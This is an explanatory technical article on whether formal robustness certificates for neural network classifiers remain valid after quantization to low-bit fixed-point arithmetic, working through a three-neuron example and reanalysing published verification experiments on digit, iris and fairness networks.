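# Does a neural network's verified robustness survive quantization?

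## What does a robustness proof cover, and what does quantization change?

Neural network verification, a branch of formal methods, tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, whereas testing checks only selected inputs. The property researchers study most is adversarial robustness, which means that a small change to an input, such as faint noise on a photograph, does not change the network's output class. Quantization compresses a network by replacing the 32-bit numbers produced by training with numbers of 8 bits or fewer, which makes the network small and fast enough for a phone, a microcontroller or a car's computer. A robustness proof usually covers the original network, not the quantized one that runs on the device.

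### A classifier and its certificate

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) uses a small classifier of handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, then two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, then ten outputs, one per digit. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Once training has fixed the roughly 52,500 weights, the network is a function f that takes 784 numbers and returns ten scores. It classifies an image as the digit with the highest score.

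Take an input x and a tolerance ε. The network is robust at x if

class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The bars with the infinity sign denote the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. All 784 pixels may change at once, each by up to ε, so the allowed inputs fill a box around x, usually called the ε-ball. A counterexample, or attack, is an x′ in the ball that the network assigns to a different class than x. A certificate is a proof that the ball contains no counterexample. A network can be robust at x and still misclassify it, so a common measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

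A verifier takes a network, a property and a time limit. It may prove the property, find a counterexample, or reach no verdict because time ran out or its method was too coarse. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest, in which a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing for reaching no verdict, and loses 150 points for a wrong verdict. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has the burden of proof. This is reasonable because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that single input.

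The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) calls a verifier sound if a property holds whenever the tool reports that it holds. A complete verifier never returns "unknown", and every violation it reports is real. Many fast methods are incomplete. They compute a region that encloses every output the network can produce for inputs in the ball. If the correct class scores highest throughout that region, robustness is proved. If another class scores highest in part of the region, the network may be able to produce those outputs, or the enclosure may just be too loose. The method cannot distinguish these cases without further work.

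Soundness is always relative to some mathematical model of the network. Many verification algorithms implicitly assume real-number arithmetic, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss how to check borderline counterexamples. Until this year, users had no standard way to specify any other arithmetic. The first version of the common query format let them state bounds on inputs and outputs but not the type of number involved. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists that gap among the old format's faults, and the new version requires users to declare a type for each input and output.

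### From real numbers to small integers

Quantization replaces real (or at least 32-bit) numbers with lower-precision ones to save memory and computation. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) reports that going from 32 to 8 bits reduces memory by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

To store a real number as an integer, quantization divides it by a chosen step size s, called the scale, rounds the result to an integer q, and clamps q to the format's range. The integer q represents the real number s·q. Many schemes also shift the grid by an integer z, called the zero point, so that q represents s·(q − z). Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, written for hardware makers who support its on-device runtime, allows this shift for inputs and intermediate values but forbids it for weights, because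 shifting the weight grid would add work at every multiplication.

A small s keeps rounding errors small, because rounding to the nearest grid point moves a value by at most s/2. But the number of grid points is fixed, so a small s also shortens the range. More values then fall outside the range and saturate, meaning they are set to its nearest endpoint.

Fixed-point formats restrict s to a power of two. In Q4, for example, four bits follow the binary point, so s is 1/16 and a signed 8-bit number ranges from −8 to 7.9375. Rescaling by a power of two takes only a bit shift, which suits cheap hardware.

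A layer in this arithmetic starts by multiplying stored weights with stored inputs. The product of two 8-bit integers can fill 16 bits, and a sum of 784 such products can need about ten more, so the hardware collects the sum in a wide register, the accumulator, typically of 32 bits. That sum lies on a finer grid than the inputs did. The hardware therefore scales it back, drops or rounds the fraction, and saturates the result so that it fits the narrow format of the next layer. For a format with F bits after the binary point, the rule that Giacobbe and colleagues use for one neuron amounts to

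Y = min( C, max( 0, B + trunc( (W₁X₁ + … + WₙXₙ) / 2^F ) ) ).

F is a number of bits, and every other capital letter is a whole number. Each W is a weight multiplied by 2^F and rounded, and B is the bias multiplied by 2^F and rounded. The X values are the stored inputs, Y is the stored output, and trunc drops the fraction. The maximum with 0 is the ReLU, and C is the largest value Y may take.

Here is one neuron with two inputs in Q3, where the step is 1/8.

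| Quantity | Real value | Stored integer | Value it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| first weight | 0.7 | 6 | 0.75 |
| second weight | −0.4 | −3 | −0.375 |
| bias | 0.3 | 2 | 0.25 |
| first input | 1.3 | 10 | 1.25 |
| second input | 0.6 | 5 | 0.625 |

In real arithmetic, the neuron's output is 0.7 × 1.3 − 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.97. In fixed point, the accumulator holds 6 × 10 − 3 × 5 = 45. Dividing by 8 gives 5.625, which truncates to 5. Adding the bias of 2 gives 7, which represents 7/8, or 0.875.

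Other conventions can give different outputs. Rounding 5.625 to the nearest integer gives 6, so the output is 8/8 = 1. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) describes the scheme behind TensorFlow Lite, which keeps the bias as a 32-bit integer on the accumulator's grid and adds it before the rescaling. On that grid 0.3 becomes 19, the accumulator holds 64, and the output is again 1. The rounding rule also varies. NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes* prescribes rounding to the nearest integer, with ties going to the even neighbour, while *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) always rounds down. For a sum of −45 in the example, rounding down gives −6 and dropping the fraction gives −5.

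"The 8-bit version of f" can refer to more than one function. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) defines a fixed-point arithmetic by the total number of bits, the number of bits after the binary point, a rounding mode, and an overflow mode for values outside the range. A proof about a quantized network must specify all four, plus the order of the operations.

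### Where the two networks come apart

The example's error of 0.095 is the sum of several errors that partly cancel. If the changes are made one at a time, rounding the weights raises the output by 0.080, rounding the inputs lowers it by 0.047, rounding the bias lowers it by 0.050, and truncation lowers it by 0.078. Such cancellation is common and helps average accuracy, but a robustness proof cannot assume it, because the proof has to hold at the worst point of the ball.

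Weight errors are fixed at conversion, but their effect varies with the input. A weight that is off by 0.05 changes the sum by 0.05 times the value it multiplies. The size of the errors depends on how well one scale fits many weights. Jacob and colleagues report two common causes of a poor fit. The ranges of weights in different channels of one layer can differ by a factor of more than 100, or a few outlying weights can stretch the scale so far that all the others lose precision. Giving each channel its own scale, as Google permits for convolution weights, eases the first problem.

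An error in a bias is a constant offset. A convolutional layer adds the same bias to many output values, so the error shifts them all in the same direction and does not average out. For this reason, and because biases are few, the scheme of Jacob and colleagues stores each one in 32 bits. The error of 0.050 in the example would have nearly vanished under that scheme.

Rounding the intermediate values has a different effect. It adds a new error at every layer, whose size depends on the input, and the next layer's weights multiply that error. A ReLU network in real arithmetic is continuous and piecewise linear, but rounding the intermediate values turns its slopes into steps. Two neighbouring inputs can then have identical scores, or scores a whole step apart.

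The input grid affects the definition of robustness. The ball around x contains infinitely many real points, but a quantized network accepts only those on its grid, so Lechner and colleagues define robustness over those points alone. If a pixel has 256 grey levels and ε is one level, each pixel has at most three allowed values. A 784-pixel image still has up to 3^784 variants, too many to try one by one. If inputs actually arrive on that grid, the restriction can only help the defender. Giacobbe and colleagues kept their input layer at 8 bits, the original precision of the images, even when the rest of the network used 6. With a coarser input grid, x itself may be rounded to a different point before it reaches the first layer.

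Saturation can produce much larger errors than rounding. Suppose the example neuron's output has to fit into four bits, so that C is 15 and the largest output is 1.875, while its inputs come in a wider format. For inputs of 4 and 0, the full-precision output is 3.1 and the quantized one is 1.875. Whether this happens depends on how the engineer set the range. For intermediate values, Google's *Post-training quantization* recommends running about 100 to 500 samples of training or validation data through the network and using the smallest and largest values that occur. An attacker's input need not resemble those samples, so a range that is wide enough for ordinary data may be too narrow somewhere in the ball. Giacobbe and colleagues avoid saturation errors because their full-precision network already caps its ReLU at 7 and they reserve enough bits that no sum overflows. Their results therefore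 show only the effect of rounding, and a deployed network with tight ranges could behave worse.

### Kinds of quantization

Not every scheme introduces all of these errors. Weight-only quantization rounds the weights but leaves the arithmetic unchanged. Its main benefit is reduced storage, and *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) notes that 8-bit weights shrink a model fourfold even on hardware without 8-bit arithmetic. Verification is simpler in this case because the quantized network is still an ordinary ReLU network with slightly different weights, so a verifier that assumes real numbers can analyze it without modification.

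Full integer quantization, which integer-only chips require, also rounds the inputs and intermediate values, using scales that the engineer fixes in advance. A middle option, which Google calls dynamic-range quantization, stores the weights as 8-bit integers and the intermediate values in floating point. According to Google's tutorial, many operations convert their inputs to 8 bits just before computing and convert the results back afterwards. The scale depends on the range of the values being converted, so the step size varies with the input. A file with 8-bit weights may use any of these schemes, and the file's size doesn't indicate which.

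Quantization methods also differ in when they introduce rounding. Post-training quantization converts a finished network with little or no further data, while quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training. In Jacob and colleagues' version, the forward pass rounds weights and intermediate values as the device will, but the stored weights stay in floating point so that training can adjust them by small amounts. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the backward pass usually ignores it. The extra work helps mostly at low bit-widths. In the 2018 whitepaper on convolutional networks, post-training quantization to 8 bits came within 2% of floating-point accuracy and quantization-aware training within 1%. With 4-bit weights, even quantization-aware training lost between 2% and 10%.

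Post-training quantization starts with a full-precision network that someone trained as a model in its own right and may have verified. In quantization-aware training, the floating-point weights are only an aid to training, so a certificate for the network that uses them unrounded would cover a network that nobody intended to run.

### Two functions and one certificate

Write f̂ for the quantized version of f. Alsmann and colleagues define the two as separate functions. In their setting f maps rational numbers to rational numbers by exact arithmetic, and f̂ maps the numbers of a finite format to numbers of the same format, with rounding after every operation. The certificate that a verifier for real-valued networks delivers is the statement

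class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)) for every real x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

What the user of the device needs is

class(f̂(x′)) = class(f̂(x)) for every x′ on the input grid with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The certificate covers only f, but the user needs a guarantee about f̂. f̂ may even classify x itself, the centre of the region, differently. Scores on a coarse grid can also tie exactly, which hardly ever happens with real numbers, and definitions of robustness treat ties differently. Liu and colleagues require the right class to score strictly higher than the others, while Giacobbe and colleagues count a tie as robust. A comparison of verdicts on f and f̂ has to use the same rule for both.

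Google's documentation rightly recommends testing accuracy after conversion, but this test does not show that robustness has survived. It compares classes only at the test inputs, and a counterexample can lie anywhere in the ball around one of them. The quantization error, f̂(x′) − f(x′), over the whole ball links the robustness of f to that of f̂. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, stress that this error is not a robustness measure. It compares two networks on one input, whereas robustness compares one network on two inputs. Without a bound on the error, a certificate for f implies nothing about f̂, and verdicts on the two can differ in either direction. The same problem arises between f and its 32-bit implementation because floating-point hardware also rounds, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point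 Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, though the rounding steps are far smaller.

We therefore need to know when a certificate for f guarantees the corresponding property of f̂, and how to prove that property when the certificate does not guarantee it.

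## How can rounding create a counterexample, or remove one?

A classifier changes its answer where one class's score overtakes another's. If the correct class leads throughout the ball, but only slightly at its weakest point, a small quantization error there can put another class ahead. The quantized network then has a counterexample that the full-precision network lacks. If the correct class is instead slightly behind at its weakest point, an error that raises its score relative to the others can remove the counterexample. Giacobbe and colleagues built a network small enough to show both effects by hand.

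### A chain of three neurons

The part of their network that matters is a chain. An input x passes through three ReLU neurons in turn:

u = 3/2 · x

v = 1 − u

y = 3/2 · v

In exact arithmetic this gives y = 3/2 · (1 − 3/2 · x). For inputs between 0 and 1/2, no value in the chain is negative, so the ReLUs have no effect. The weights and bias are multiples of 1/2, so every format from Q1 upwards stores them exactly. If the format also stores x exactly, errors can arise only when the hardware multiplies by 3/2 and drops the part of the product that doesn't fit.

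Here is the calculation for x = 1/2.

| Step | Exact | Q3 | Q2 | Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 · x before truncation | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| u | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| v = 1 − u | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3/2 · v before truncation | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| y | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Q3 has a step size of 1/8, so it represents every value exactly. Q2 has a step size of 1/4, so it represents the first product exactly but truncates 3/8 to 1/4. Q1 has a step size of 1/2, so truncation already loses 1/4 in the first product. This makes u too small, and the subtraction then makes v too large. The second truncation removes only part of the excess, so y is too high.

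Giacobbe and colleagues define truncation as rounding towards zero but implement it with an arithmetic right shift, which rounds towards minus infinity, as *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The chain never produces a negative sum with a fractional part to truncate, so the table is correct under either rule.

Let the sample be x = 0 with ε = 1/2, and suppose that inputs cannot be negative, as with pixel brightness, so the allowed inputs run from 0 to 1/2. The chain becomes a classifier that assigns the sample's class as long as y exceeds some threshold, and the comparison is exact. This input range and the thresholds below are illustrative. In the paper, a zero weight and a bias of 1/2 fix the start of the chain at 1/2, and the network's only input sets the rival class's score.

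Q1 has two allowed inputs, Q2 has three and Q3 has five, so y is easy to compute for each one. A dash marks an input that is not on the format's grid.

| x | Exact | Q3 | Q2 | Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | 1.219 | 1.25 | – | – |
| 1/4 | 0.938 | 0.875 | 1 | – |
| 3/8 | 0.656 | 0.75 | – | – |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The exact network also accepts every real number in between, but its output falls in a straight line from 1.5 to 0.375, so it is lowest at x = 1/2.

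### Three ways for the verdicts to disagree

The position of the threshold decides which of the four networks are robust.

| Threshold | Exact | Q3 | Q2 | Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/16 = 0.3125 | robust | robust | attackable at 1/2 | robust |
| 7/16 = 0.4375 | attackable from 17/36 up | attackable at 1/2 | attackable at 1/2 | robust |
| 11/16 = 0.6875 | attackable from 13/36 up | attackable at 1/2 | attackable at 1/2 | attackable at 1/2 |

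With the threshold at 5/16, the exact network is robust by a margin of 1/16, and a verifier that assumes real arithmetic would correctly certify it. The Q2 network outputs 1/4 at x = 1/2 and changes class, so anyone who deployed it relying on that certificate would not have the robustness guarantee.

At 7/16, every x from 17/36 (about 0.472) to 1/2 is a counterexample for the exact network. The Q1 network has none, because rounding makes its output at x = 1/2 too high by 1/8. Coarse arithmetic is not beneficial in general, since an error that favours one class at some input works against the other class there.

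With the threshold at 11/16, all four networks can be attacked, but an input that works against one may fail against another. Suppose a verifier finds the counterexample x = 3/8 in the exact network, where y is 0.656. Given the same input, the Q3 network computes u = 9/16, truncates it to 1/2, and outputs y = 3/4, which is above the threshold, so the attack fails. Another input, x = 1/2, does succeed against Q3. If an engineer tries a verifier's counterexample on the device and gets the right answer, this shows only that this one input is harmless.

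Giacobbe and colleagues call these outcomes a false negative, a false positive and an invalid attack. "Positive" and "negative" refer to whether the real-valued network is found to have an attack. Invalid attacks also appear in work on attacks that don't come from verifiers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) cites two earlier studies that both found that attacks transfer less well between versions of a network with different levels of quantization, though they disagreed about whether quantization protects the network.

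Rounding the inputs alone can break a guarantee. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) gives an example with two ReLU neurons, one computing 2a − 3b and the other a + 4b, whose sum must not fall below 2.7. At a = 0.749 and b = 0.498, the exact sum is 2.745. With six bits after the binary point, the sum is about 2.69 and the property fails. The weights are whole numbers, so the error comes entirely from truncating the inputs to 47/64 and 31/64. If the inputs had been rounded to the nearest grid points, 48/64 and 32/64, the sum would have been 2.75 and the property would have held.

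### Why more bits can make the verdict worse

A network that is robust at one bit-width can lose that robustness at a higher one. In the chain with threshold 5/16, Q1 is robust, Q2 is not, and Q3 is robust again.

Write e₁ for the amount that the first truncation removes and e₂ for the amount that the second removes. Then

computed y = exact y + 3/2 · e₁ − e₂.

The first loss raises the result because the subtraction reverses its sign, and the last weight increases it by half. The errors at x = 1/2 are as follows.

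| Format | Step | e₁ | e₂ | Error in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | +1/8 |
| Q2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| Q3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each truncation removes less than one step s, so the error in y always lies between −s and 3/2 · s. Every extra bit halves that range, and once the range is narrower than the margin, the verdict cannot flip. Where the error falls within the range depends on the remainders left by the products, which do not change in a regular way as bits are added. The Q3 network is exact at x = 1/2 but not in general, because in any of these formats, multiplying an odd stored input by 3/2 leaves a remainder of half a step, which truncation removes.

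The negative weight is essential to the example. If a network truncated a positive number only once, a finer grid could never give a smaller result, because every point of the coarse grid is also on the finer one. The chain truncates twice with a change of sign in between, so the two truncation errors shift y in opposite directions. Going from Q1 to Q2 removes the first error and lowers y, then going from Q2 to Q3 removes the second and raises it. Trained networks mix positive and negative weights in every layer, so opposing errors like these are normal in them.

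Rounding can also remove a counterexample. Take a sample at x = 1 with ε = 1/2, and suppose its class holds while y stays below 5/16. In exact arithmetic, the ReLU makes v zero from x = 2/3 upwards, so a counterexample can occur only near x = 1/2. There the exact and Q3 networks output 3/8 and the Q1 network outputs 1/2, all above the limit. The Q2 network outputs 1/4 at x = 1/2 and 0 at its other allowed inputs. Q2 is now the only robust network of the four, because of the same −1/8 error that made it the only vulnerable one before.

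Rounding to the nearest grid point does not fix this. It halves the largest possible error of a single operation, but it can move a value back and forth as bits are added, whereas a single truncation moves it in only one direction. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that 5/16 rounds to 1/2 in Q1, to 1/4 in Q2 and to 3/8 in Q3. The Q3 result is a tie that they round up, and rounding ties to the even neighbour would give 1/4. The number 1/3 also rounds to 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8, without any tie. Weights are usually rounded to nearest, so in an ordinary network they too can move back and forth as the bit-width changes.

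At x = 1/2, rounding to nearest makes the chain output 0 in Q1, 1/2 in Q2 and 3/8 in Q3, whether ties go up or to the even neighbour. With the threshold at 7/16, Q2 is robust, while Q1, Q3 and the exact network are attackable. Under truncation, Q1 was the robust one. Two devices could therefore hold the same weights in the same format, yet one could be robust and the other attackable because their multipliers round differently.

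Trained networks show the same reversals. In the digit classifier of Giacobbe and colleagues, some images were robust at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* gives more detailed results for a network with seven hidden neurons that identifies three species of iris from four measurements. Each property covers a box around a typical flower of one species, and the verifier checked it at every bit-width from 6 to 32. For one box around *Iris versicolor*, the property held at 6 bits, failed at 7, held at 8, failed from 9 to 11, and held from 12 upwards. For a box of the same relative size around *Iris setosa*, it failed only at 8 bits. For a larger setosa box, it failed at every width from 8 to 31 and held at 32, so getting the same result at many consecutive widths does not guarantee that result at the next.

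According to the paper, these properties are already close to failing. A property becomes less safe as the box grows, and near the point where it starts to fail, any small change to the implementation can change the result. Even the table that replaced the network's curved activation function could do so. In a second network, which recognizes vowels, one counterexample found with a table of one-decimal resolution disappeared at two decimals.

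All the iris properties held at 6 bits, probably because the network could hardly distinguish one flower from another. The format needs all 6 bits for the sign and the whole part, which leaves none for fractions, so the inputs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, can only be stored as 0 or 1. Larger samples are needed to measure how often verdicts change at more useful bit-widths.

How much these cases matter depends on how many inputs lie close to the turning point. The chain shows that rounding can reverse a verdict, and the iris network shows that this can also happen in a trained network, but both were examined where a small change could flip the verdict.

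### Counterexamples between grid points

The counterexamples so far appeared or disappeared because the arithmetic inside the network changed. Restricting inputs to a grid can also remove counterexamples, even if all later computation is exact.

Suppose the chain's threshold stays at 7/16 and ε falls from 0.5 to 0.48. The exact network can still be attacked with any x between 17/36 and 0.48. Q1, Q2 and Q3 have no grid points in that interval, so all three quantized networks are robust. Q7 is the first format with a point there, 61/128 (about 0.477), and the Q7 network does change class at it. The extra bits bring the counterexample back simply by making it available as an input.

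Restricting f to grid inputs can remove counterexamples but not add them. Rounding inside f̂ can still create new ones at grid points, as it does for Q2 at x = 1/2 when the threshold is 5/16.

Real-valued counterexamples can also fall between grid points in ordinary image classifiers, even without quantized weights, because image files store brightness in whole numbers from 0 to 255. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) tested how many of the altered images produced by 20 attack and verification tools still fooled the network after conversion to whole-number pixels. With default settings, 14 tools lost some of them. The verifier MIPVerify found counterexamples for 42 of 100 images in its introductory demonstration, and none survived. Another verifier, Planet, lost 54%, while DeepPoly lost about 2%. The settings and networks differed from tool to tool, so these figures do not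 rank the tools, but they show that a verifier that is complete over the real numbers can be incomplete for the images a classifier receives.

The losses were largest for attacks that stop just past the class boundary. A simple method that moves pixels by a large fixed amount lost 0.03% of its attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, lost 90%. Another method lost none at first, but also lost 90% once a search for the boundary was added.

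In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner solve for real-valued pixels and then round each to the nearest whole level. They say that rounding weakens the attack slightly, but that the effect cannot be ignored when the changes to the image are very small. If rounding breaks the attack, they change one pixel at a time until it works again. In the 2019 study, this repair recovered many of the lost attacks on handwritten digits without larger changes to the images. So when rounding removes a counterexample, there may well be another at a neighbouring grid point, and only a search of the grid itself can rule that out.

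Such a search needs a ball defined on the grid. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a verifier for quantized networks, measures distance in whole steps from the quantized input. In its running example, an input coordinate of 0.616 becomes 10/16 = 0.625 in a format with steps of 1/16. A radius of four steps, or 0.25, then reaches up to 14/16 = 0.875, while the real-valued ball of the same radius around the original input ends at 0.866. The grid ball therefore contains a point outside the real-valued ball, and a certificate for the original input would not cover that point even if the network's arithmetic were exact.

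Rounding inputs as they arrive causes a similar problem. In the chain with ε = 0.48, if an attacker can supply the real value 0.48 to a Q3 device that rounds inputs to the nearest representable value, the device converts it to 1/2. That point lies outside the ball that a grid-based proof would have checked, and the network outputs 3/8 there, which changes the class.

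## How often does the verdict change, and how does that depend on the number of bits?

To count changed verdicts, researchers need an exact answer for the full-precision network and for each quantized version, on the same inputs and with the same ε. Few such counts exist because exact verification of quantized networks is slow. In November 2026, Debbas and colleagues still described it as computationally demanding and hard to scale. The most complete count remains the one Giacobbe and colleagues published in 2020 with their chain of three neurons.

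### A digit classifier at five bit-widths

They trained their 890-neuron digit classifier in floating point, then rounded it to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 bits with no further training. Every format uses four bits for the sign and integer part, so the 6-bit network has two fractional bits and the 10-bit network has six. They checked robustness on the first 300 test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε equal to one grey level for the first 200 images and two for the other 100. They verified the full-precision network with Reluplex, a complete verifier for real-valued ReLU networks, and the quantized networks with their own bit-exact method. Each run had up to 16 hours. For 56 images, at least one run timed out, which left 244 with a verdict at every precision. The full-precision network was robust on 223 of these and attackable on 21.

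An image counts as a lost guarantee if the full-precision network is robust on it and the quantized one is not, and as a removed counterexample if only the full-precision network can be attacked on it. The paper gives both as percentages of all 244 images. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of images, so each count can also be expressed as a share of the images that could have changed in that direction.

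| Bits | Lost guarantees (share of 244) | Share of the 223 robust | Removed counterexamples (share of 244) | Share of the 21 attackable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61 (25.0%) | 27.4% | 8 (3.3%) | 38.1% |
| 7 | 16 (6.6%) | 7.2% | 4 (1.6%) | 19.0% |
| 8 | 7 (2.9%) | 3.1% | 1 (0.4%) | 4.8% |
| 9 | 1 (0.4%) | 0.4% | 1 (0.4%) | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1 (0.4%) | 0.4% | 1 (0.4%) | 4.8% |

Of the 223 robustness certificates for the full-precision network, more than a quarter would be false for the 6-bit network and about one in 32 for the 8-bit network. These shares matter most to someone who holds such certificates. Counterexamples removed by quantization look rare in the paper's percentages only because few images were attackable to begin with. At every bit width, an attackable image was more likely to change its verdict than a robust one, but there were only 21 attackable images, so each counts for almost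 five percentage points.

### Lost robustness or lost accuracy?

The 6-bit network is also much worse at reading digits. These are the results on the same 244 images.

| Precision | Correct without attack | Robust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 179 (73.4%) | 170 (69.7%) | 9 |
| 7 bits | 224 (91.8%) | 211 (86.5%) | 13 |
| 8 bits | 225 (92.2%) | 217 (88.9%) | 8 |
| 9 bits | 230 (94.3%) | 223 (91.4%) | 7 |
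| 10 bits | 233 (95.5%) | 223 (91.4%) | 10 |
| full precision | 231 (94.7%) | 223 (91.4%) | 8 |

How much of the loss is due to poor accuracy depends on what "robust" meant in the experiment. The paper's formula compares each altered image with the class that the network gives the unaltered one, so an image that the network misclassifies could still be robust. The experiment seems to have required the correct digit instead, because the robust share is always below the accuracy and within about five points of it, even at 6 bits, where accuracy is 21 points lower than at full precision. If it did, every image that the network misclassifies before any alteration counts as attackable.

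On that reading, the 6-bit network misclassifies 65 images and is not robust on 74, so an attacker could change only nine of its correct classifications. At least 52 of the 61 lost guarantees are therefore for images that the 6-bit network misclassifies without any attack. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal these errors. At 8 bits, the same arithmetic allows any number of the seven lost guarantees, from none to all, to be misclassifications of this kind.

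Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that acceptable robustness takes more bits than acceptable accuracy. They set the threshold at 90%, which accuracy clears at 7 bits and robustness at 9. But at full precision, accuracy is 94.7% and robustness is 91.4%, so robustness can fall much less before it misses the threshold. Compared with full precision, the 8-bit network has six fewer correct images and six fewer robust ones. At 6 bits the losses are 52 and 53. The two losses clearly differ only at 7 bits, where the network loses seven correct images and twelve robust ones. They report a gap between accuracy and robustness of 3 to 4 points at all widths, but their figures give 5.3 points at 7 bits.

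Six-bit arithmetic does not always do this much damage. The same researchers tested a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons and 98.56% accuracy, and proved its 6-bit version robust for 99% of the tested images. They could not say how many guarantees were lost through quantization, because Reluplex had numerical problems on the full-precision version. At 7 bits and above, every run on the quantized versions timed out.

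### How much one image can show

At 9 and 10 bits, each 0.4% in the results is a single image. With a 95% confidence interval, one case in 223 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, and one case in 21 with a rate of up to about 24%. The robust share at both bit widths equals that of the full-precision network only because one lost guarantee and one removed counterexample cancel out, so comparing robust shares alone would not have revealed either change.

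Giacobbe and colleagues note that the verifier Reluplex computes in floating point and that their comparison ignores its rounding errors. Only one guarantee was lost at 10 bits, so a single wrong verdict on the full-precision network could have created that loss or hidden another.

The 56 missing images are a bigger problem, because they are probably not a random sample. Zhang and colleagues found that their verifier QVIP solved the fewest cases when ε was close to the point where images stop being robust. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023), which presents another exact verifier, reports that its hardest cases also lay near the largest safe radius. A small rounding error is most likely to change the verdict for images near that point. Dropping timeouts may therefore have removed many of the changes the digit experiment was meant to count. At 10 bits, two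 of 244 images changed their verdict, or 0.8%. If all 56 missing images had changed as well, the rate would be 58 of 300, or 19%. The true rate is probably far below 19%, but it may well be above 0.8%.

The totals also don't show that some images were robust at 7 bits but attackable at both 9 and 10. The paper does not report how many, but its counts imply between two and five. Four of the 21 attackable images became robust at 7 bits, but only one did so at 9 and one at 10, so at least two of the four were attackable at both. The upper limit of five counts all four, plus the possible lost guarantee. Other images were attackable at 7 bits and robust at 8.

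### Attacks that fail and attacks that a search misses

Among the images where both networks could be attacked, the counterexample that Reluplex found for the full-precision network failed on the quantized one for one of 13 images at 6 bits (8%), one of 17 at 7 (6%), two of 20 at 8 (10%), and four of 20 at both 9 and 10 (20%). Giacobbe and colleagues take the rise as a sign that attacks have to be more precisely targeted at higher precision, but it amounts to only three images. These figures also exclude the images where quantization removed every counterexample, and the original attack fails on those too. When they are included, the attack failed on nine of the 21 images at 6 bits, five at 7, three at 8, and five at both 9 and 10. At least three attacks failed at each width, but there is no clear trend.

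A search aimed at the quantized network itself can miss counterexamples too. The iterative fast gradient sign method changes the image in small steps that follow the network's gradient. In the experiment, it missed three of the 74 attackable images at 6 bits, four of 33 at 7, two of 27 at 8 and two of 21 at 9. It missed none at 10 bits or in the floating-point network. If the attackable images include misclassified ones, which need no search, these figures understate how often the method fails when a search is needed. The 6- to 9-bit networks together would then have only 37 cases that required a search, and the method missed 11 of them, or about 30%.

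*On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* measured robustness only by attacking, using a single-step gradient attack on a digit classifier with one hidden layer and weights of 1 to 10 bits. Fewer bits tended to make the network look more robust, and 1-bit weights looked best of all. In the exact counts above, by contrast, the robust share falls as bits are removed. The two results may not contradict each other, since the networks and perturbation sizes differ, but an attack that fails more often at low precision does not prove that there are fewer counterexamples.

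### Guarantees that weaken while accuracy holds

Robustness and accuracy fell together in the digit experiment, so it is weak evidence that an accuracy test can miss a loss of robustness. Two other experiments provide stronger evidence.

The first, also by Giacobbe and colleagues, concerns fairness rather than robustness. They trained a network on a public dataset of 1,000 students to predict a mathematics score from 0 to 100, given gender, parents' education, lunch plan and whether the student had taken a preparation course. In the data, male students average 68.73 points and female students 63.63. The verifier looked for the largest gap in predicted score between two students who differ only in gender, which, like robustness, is a worst-case property over all possible inputs. The bound on the gap was 22 points at 6 bits, 17 at 7, 16 at 8, and 15 at both 9 and 10. The average prediction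 error stayed between 4.14 and 4.59 points and was highest at 10 bits, where the bound was lowest. Training had simulated 7-bit rounding, so the 6-bit version ran in a coarser format than the network was trained for. There is no full-precision figure, so the experiment does not show how much of the 15-point gap existed before quantization.

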